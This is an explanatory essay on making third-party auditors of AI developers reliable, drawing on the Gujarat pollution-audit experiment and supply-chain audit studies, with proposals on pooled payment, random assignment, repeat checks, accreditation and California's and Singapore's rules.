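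*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that, before the experiment began, the regulator, the auditors and the factories all told the researchers that audit results were unreliable. This was despite rules that looked strict. Auditors had to be recertified every two years, could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report. But factories reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit (roughly $480 at the time), while a proper audit of a typical textile factory cost about 40,000. The low prices suggested that some auditors were not taking all the measurements they reported.

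### What the experiment changed

The experiment covered all 473 factories in two regions of Gujarat that appeared to need an audit, and ran for two years from 2009. The ordinary system continued at 240 of them, chosen at random. For the other 233, the researchers and the regulator changed several things at once:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the cost of the work.
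- Engineering colleges made unannounced repeat measurements for a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, the half of auditors whose readings best matched the repeat measurements earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated measurements at some factories in the ordinary system, without warning the auditors. The table's figures combine eight pollutants and are calculated from the researchers' estimates. "Just below the limit" means between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit.

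| Share of readings | Ordinary system | Changed system |
|---|---|---|
| Within the legal limit, according to auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| Within the legal limit on repeat measurement | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Difference | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |
| Just below the limit, according to auditors | 36.7% | 17.9% |
| Just below the limit on repeat measurement | 9.7% | 9.4% |

The bunching was most extreme for particles in the smoke from factories' boilers. In the ordinary system, auditors reported 73 per cent of these readings as just below the limit. In the repeat measurements, 19 per cent were just below the limit and 59 per cent were above it. If factories had been cleaning their smoke just enough to comply, the repeat measurements would have bunched just below the limit too.

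These figures give a rough estimate of f, the share of deficient cases that pass. In the ordinary system, 44.3 per cent of readings were over the limit on repeat measurement, and auditors passed about 65 per cent of those. In the changed system, they passed about 14 per cent of the readings that were over the limit. Both shares could be higher, because any readings under the limit that auditors reported as over it would offset some of the false passes. Of the readings that passed, about 34 per cent were really over the limit in the ordinary system and about 8 per cent in the changed one.

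The improvement came from the same audit firms reporting differently, not from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. In the second year, 15 of the 34 firms worked under both systems at once. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm with itself over both years and found that it was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as legal at factories in the changed system. All of these firms were certified, so certification alone had not made them accurate.

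### Did the factories pollute less?

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the factories. On average, it was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the changed system than in the ordinary one, and nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution. A few extremely dirty factories in the ordinary system account for part of the difference, and capping the top 1 per cent of readings cuts the estimate to 0.11.

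The share of readings within the legal limit rose only from 57 to 60 per cent, which could be chance. The factories that cleaned up were mostly the dirtiest, which had the most to fear from an accurate report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a factory's utilities in under 10 per cent of cases where its own inspectors found pollution less than 1.5 times the limit, and in over 70 per cent where they found more than ten times the limit. Accurate audits might therefore change developers' behaviour less under the Illinois law, where a bad verdict is not in itself an offence.

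### Which parts of the package mattered?

The design cannot separate the effects of the changes, because every factory in the changed system got all of them. But when accuracy pay began, the pollution that auditors reported in the changed system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the ordinary one. The timing suggests that the payments helped, although something else could have happened at the same moment. Higher fees alone are an unlikely explanation, since firms working under both systems had the extra income when auditing in either one.

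Duflo and colleagues argue that higher fees, repeat measurements and random assignment each depend on the others to work. An auditor who earns more but faces no checks can take the money and skip the measurements. Repeat measurements do little if factories choose their auditors, because auditors known for leniency still attract clients. Random assignment doesn't help if the fee is too low to pay for the work.

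The central fund used money raised for the study, so the experiment did not test a levy on the factories. It also lasted only two years, and the researchers warn that over time the people making the repeat measurements might collude with the auditors. Under strong assumptions, they tentatively estimate a cost of $1,300 per factory, including some of the cost of cleaner equipment, and a benefit of $7,300.

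### Who pays for audits of supply chains

Payment may matter less when the audited company can't also choose its auditor. Many large brands hire "social auditors" to check whether their suppliers use child labour, underpay workers or block fire exits. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed 16,795 of these audits, which one large company carried out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. The average audit reported 6.5 violations.

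| Difference between audits | Violations reported |
|---|---|
| The factory or its agent pays, instead of the brand | 0.6 fewer |
| An auditor has been to the factory before | 0.3 fewer |
| The team's best-trained member has taken one more in-house course | 0.14 more |
| The team has men and women, instead of only men | Nearly 0.5 more |
| The visit is unannounced | 0.2 more, possibly by chance |

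More experienced teams also reported more violations, though each extra year of experience added less than the one before. Having a team member with a graduate degree made no clear difference. This suggests that practice in finding faults may be a better entry requirement for AI auditors than academic qualifications.

Audits that the factory paid for reported 8 per cent fewer violations, a much smaller effect than the one in Gujarat. One reason may be that the brands usually decided which factories to audit and who would pay, so a factory had less chance to choose a lenient auditor. The comparison with Gujarat is loose because Short and colleagues compared audits of the same factory at different times, adjusting for other differences such as the number of earlier audits, rather than running an experiment. They also had no repeat checks, so they could not tell whether a team that reported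 more violations was more accurate or just fussier.

Strict auditing can still be cooperative. In another study of social audits, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) found that suppliers' working conditions improved more when auditors were highly trained, especially when the monitoring programme also signalled a cooperative approach.

### How AI developers choose their assessors

AI developers have more control over their assessments than the factories in Gujarat had. The High Court at least fixed the number of visits and the format of the report. An AI developer usually grants access to non-public information through a custom contract, and Brundage and colleagues note that the public rarely sees its terms. These terms can let the developer influence the scope, timing and publication of the work. Anthropic's veto over METR's review of its risk report is one example.

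The White House accord does little to change this. Desai, whose firm sells such audits, points out that the accord does not define who may conduct an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm that helped design a developer's controls could later assess them.

A developer can influence an audit's result without offering a bribe. Suppose Alder pays its auditor $500,000 a year, whatever the verdict, and $100,000 of that is profit. If Alder would keep the auditor for another four years after a pass but replace it after a failure, failing Alder would cost the auditor $400,000 in future profit.

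### Remedies

Under **pooled payment**, developers would pay into a fund that pays the auditors, so an auditor's income would not depend on satisfying any one client. The public inspector of American accounting firms already gets its money in a similar way. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit.

To stop developers from shopping for a lenient auditor, an independent body could assign each developer one at random from a list of qualified firms without conflicts of interest. Assigning a new auditor every year would waste a lot of effort, because an auditor needs months to understand how a developer works. For complex audits, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than one year. A three-year term might be reasonable for AI, with some of the team changing every year, because returning auditors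 reported slightly fewer violations in the supply-chain study.

**Fixed terms** would settle access and publication before anyone knows the findings. Anthropic proposed some in June 2026, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report and the developer's most capable models, and could question the company. It would then publish a review that also judges whether the redactions were appropriate. It could publish any concerns, including about the developer's behavior during the review, as long as it disclosed no confidential information. These terms would protect the report, but the developer would still hire the evaluator and so could shop for a lenient one.

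Repeat audits by a second team would show how often the first team was wrong. They are harder to arrange for AI than for smoke, because a developer may change its model or procedures between visits. The developer could preserve the access logs, test records and model version that the first team used, so that both teams judge the same evidence.

Paying AI auditors for accuracy would need more care than it did in Gujarat. When developers meet nearly every criterion, even careless auditors will mostly agree with a second team. Bonuses should therefore depend on how many of the unmet criteria or planted faults an auditor finds, with a deduction for false alarms.

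**Auditor accreditation** would set a minimum level of competence. Brundage and colleagues propose several tiers of accreditation and endorsements for particular specialities. They also want a waiting period before auditors can work for a developer or developers' staff can become auditors.

**A public inspector of auditors** could check whether accredited firms do good work. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation and whose standards would need government approval. Such a body would also need to publish its own results, so that readers could see whether it approved nearly every applicant, as the US government has done with hospital accreditors.

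Other proposals would rely less on a market of competing auditors. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* describes proposals for a single testing organisation, a government body that approves systems before release, and outside assessors who work inside AI companies. It warns that a badly designed system could protect the companies more than the public.

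### Objections and replies

Developers have good reason to care who sees their model weights and training methods, because an auditor they did not choose might be careless or also work for a competitor. To reduce this risk, the body that assigns auditors could let each developer reject one or two of them for stated reasons, and it could publish how often developers do so. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on the developer's premises. AI tools could also summarise material that is too sensitive to share directly.

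Few people can judge whether a test for dangerous capabilities is any good, and random assignment might send them to the wrong developer. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors subcontract or form consortia to cover what a single firm lacks. The body that assigns auditors could then pick consortia at random instead of individual firms. Better pay may also attract more auditors. In Gujarat, more auditors volunteered for the changed system than it could use, but they were already certified, and training new AI specialists will take longer.

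Critics also object to approving auditors before anyone has agreed on what a good audit is. A witness for the California Chamber of Commerce told legislators that a register of AI auditors was "premature" without objective standards, according to Citizen Portal. Approval could make weak auditors look trustworthy. But repeat checks don't require a complete account of what makes a good audit, and their results would show which auditors make the most mistakes and on which criteria.

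Desai warns that expensive audits could shut out smaller developers. A levy based on revenue would help. If six audits cost $500,000 each and repeat checks added 20 per cent, the total would be $3.6 million a year. Developers with a combined revenue of $36 billion could cover this with a levy of 0.01 per cent. Hazel, with revenue of $5 million, would owe $500, compared with at least $300,000 for an audit at the lowest of the four assurance levels. The largest developers would pay for most of their smaller competitors' audits, which they might resist.

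An approval system also costs money to run. A California Senate committee reported in 2025 that the state agency expected to spend $5 million to $10 million a year on an early version of the auditor register. That is more than the six audits in this example cost.

### What California and Singapore require

California's SB 813 addresses the most obvious conflict of interest. According to the text published by GovBuddy, a designated verification organisation may accept payment at reasonable market rates from the developer it assesses, but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the result. The organisation must also reach its conclusions free from the developer's control. This would not change the incentives of Alder's auditor, whose fee is already the same for a pass and a failure and who stands to lose only future work.

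The state agency must consider conflicts of interest, poor records, false statements and cybersecurity lapses when it decides how to suspend organisations. Each organisation must report every year on its methods and any relevant changes in its funding. The law does not require these reports to include pass rates or error rates, but the agency could probably ask for both, because the law lists only the minimum the agency must consider when writing the designation criteria.

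The companion bill, AB 1405, sets rules for individual auditors. According to CalMatters' summary, they may not negotiate for or accept a job with a company while auditing it, or conduct an audit if a financial or business relationship would be expected to impair their objectivity. An audit firm may not retaliate against employees who report wrongdoing. The agency can investigate violations and remove a firm from the register.

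Singapore's scheme concentrates on testers' competence. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*, which the foundation planned to open in the third quarter of 2026, accredits firms that test generative AI applications. It checks their technical skills against published guidelines and also reviews their track record, finances and capacity. Accreditation is free and lasts 12 months. The foundation warns that it doesn't guarantee the safety of the systems that accredited firms test, and that a test doesn't cover later changes to a system.

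The foundation also offers to introduce accredited firms to potential customers. That may help a young industry grow, but it gives the foundation an interest in having many accredited firms as well as good ones.

| | Changed system in Gujarat | California, 2026 | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | Researchers, at random | Developer may choose | Customer may choose |
| Who pays | Central fund | Developer may pay | Not in the published criteria |
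| Fee independent of a favourable result | Yes | Yes, for designated organisations | Not in the published criteria |
| Repeat checks of the auditor's findings | 20 per cent of readings | Not required | Not in the published criteria |
| Approval of auditors | Certification, as before | Designation and a register | Accreditation for 12 months |

### Publishing each auditor's record

A public record for every auditor would help readers judge how far to trust its passes. The record could give the number of audits started, abandoned and completed, the share of developers that passed, and the share of criteria marked as met. It would also show how often a second team disagreed with the auditor. Assigning auditors to developers at random would make these figures fairer to compare, since an auditor that chose its clients might have a high pass rate because those clients were unusually safe.

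The second team should recheck findings drawn at random, including passes. Developers will ask for a second opinion when they fail a criterion but hardly ever when they pass. If the team rechecked only disputed failures, the only errors it could find would be cases where auditors were too strict, and auditors would learn to be lenient.

Suppose two auditors, Quill and Reed, each audit three developers on 30 criteria, and a second team rechecks 30 of each auditor's 90 findings.

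| | Quill | Reed |
|---|---|---|
| Developers passed | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Rechecked criteria that the auditor had marked as met | 25 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Rechecked criteria that the second team found unmet | 6 | 6 |
| False passes among those six | 1 (17%) | 5 (83%) |
| Likely range of the false-pass rate (95 per cent confidence) | 3 to 56% | 44 to 97% |

The auditors' pass rates for whole developers are identical. Even if they differed, three audits each would be far too few to compare the auditors. If Quill had passed one of its three developers and Reed all three, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 40 per cent of the time.

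The false-pass rates are more useful, but the record should show them as a share of the unmet criteria, next to the actual counts. Reed missed five of the six failures, yet still agreed with the second team on 25 of the 30 criteria, or 83 per cent.

Six unmet criteria is still a very small sample. Even if the auditors were equally good, chance would produce a gap as large as the one between Quill and Reed about 8 per cent of the time. To estimate a false-pass rate of around 20 per cent to within 10 points, the second team would need about 61 unmet criteria, which would take about ten years at six a year. Planting ten realistic faults a year would shorten this to about four years. By then, an auditor might have changed its staff and methods, so the scheme should publish each year's counts as well as the running total. The early figures could reveal an auditor that misses most failures, but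 they would be too imprecise to rank two careful ones.
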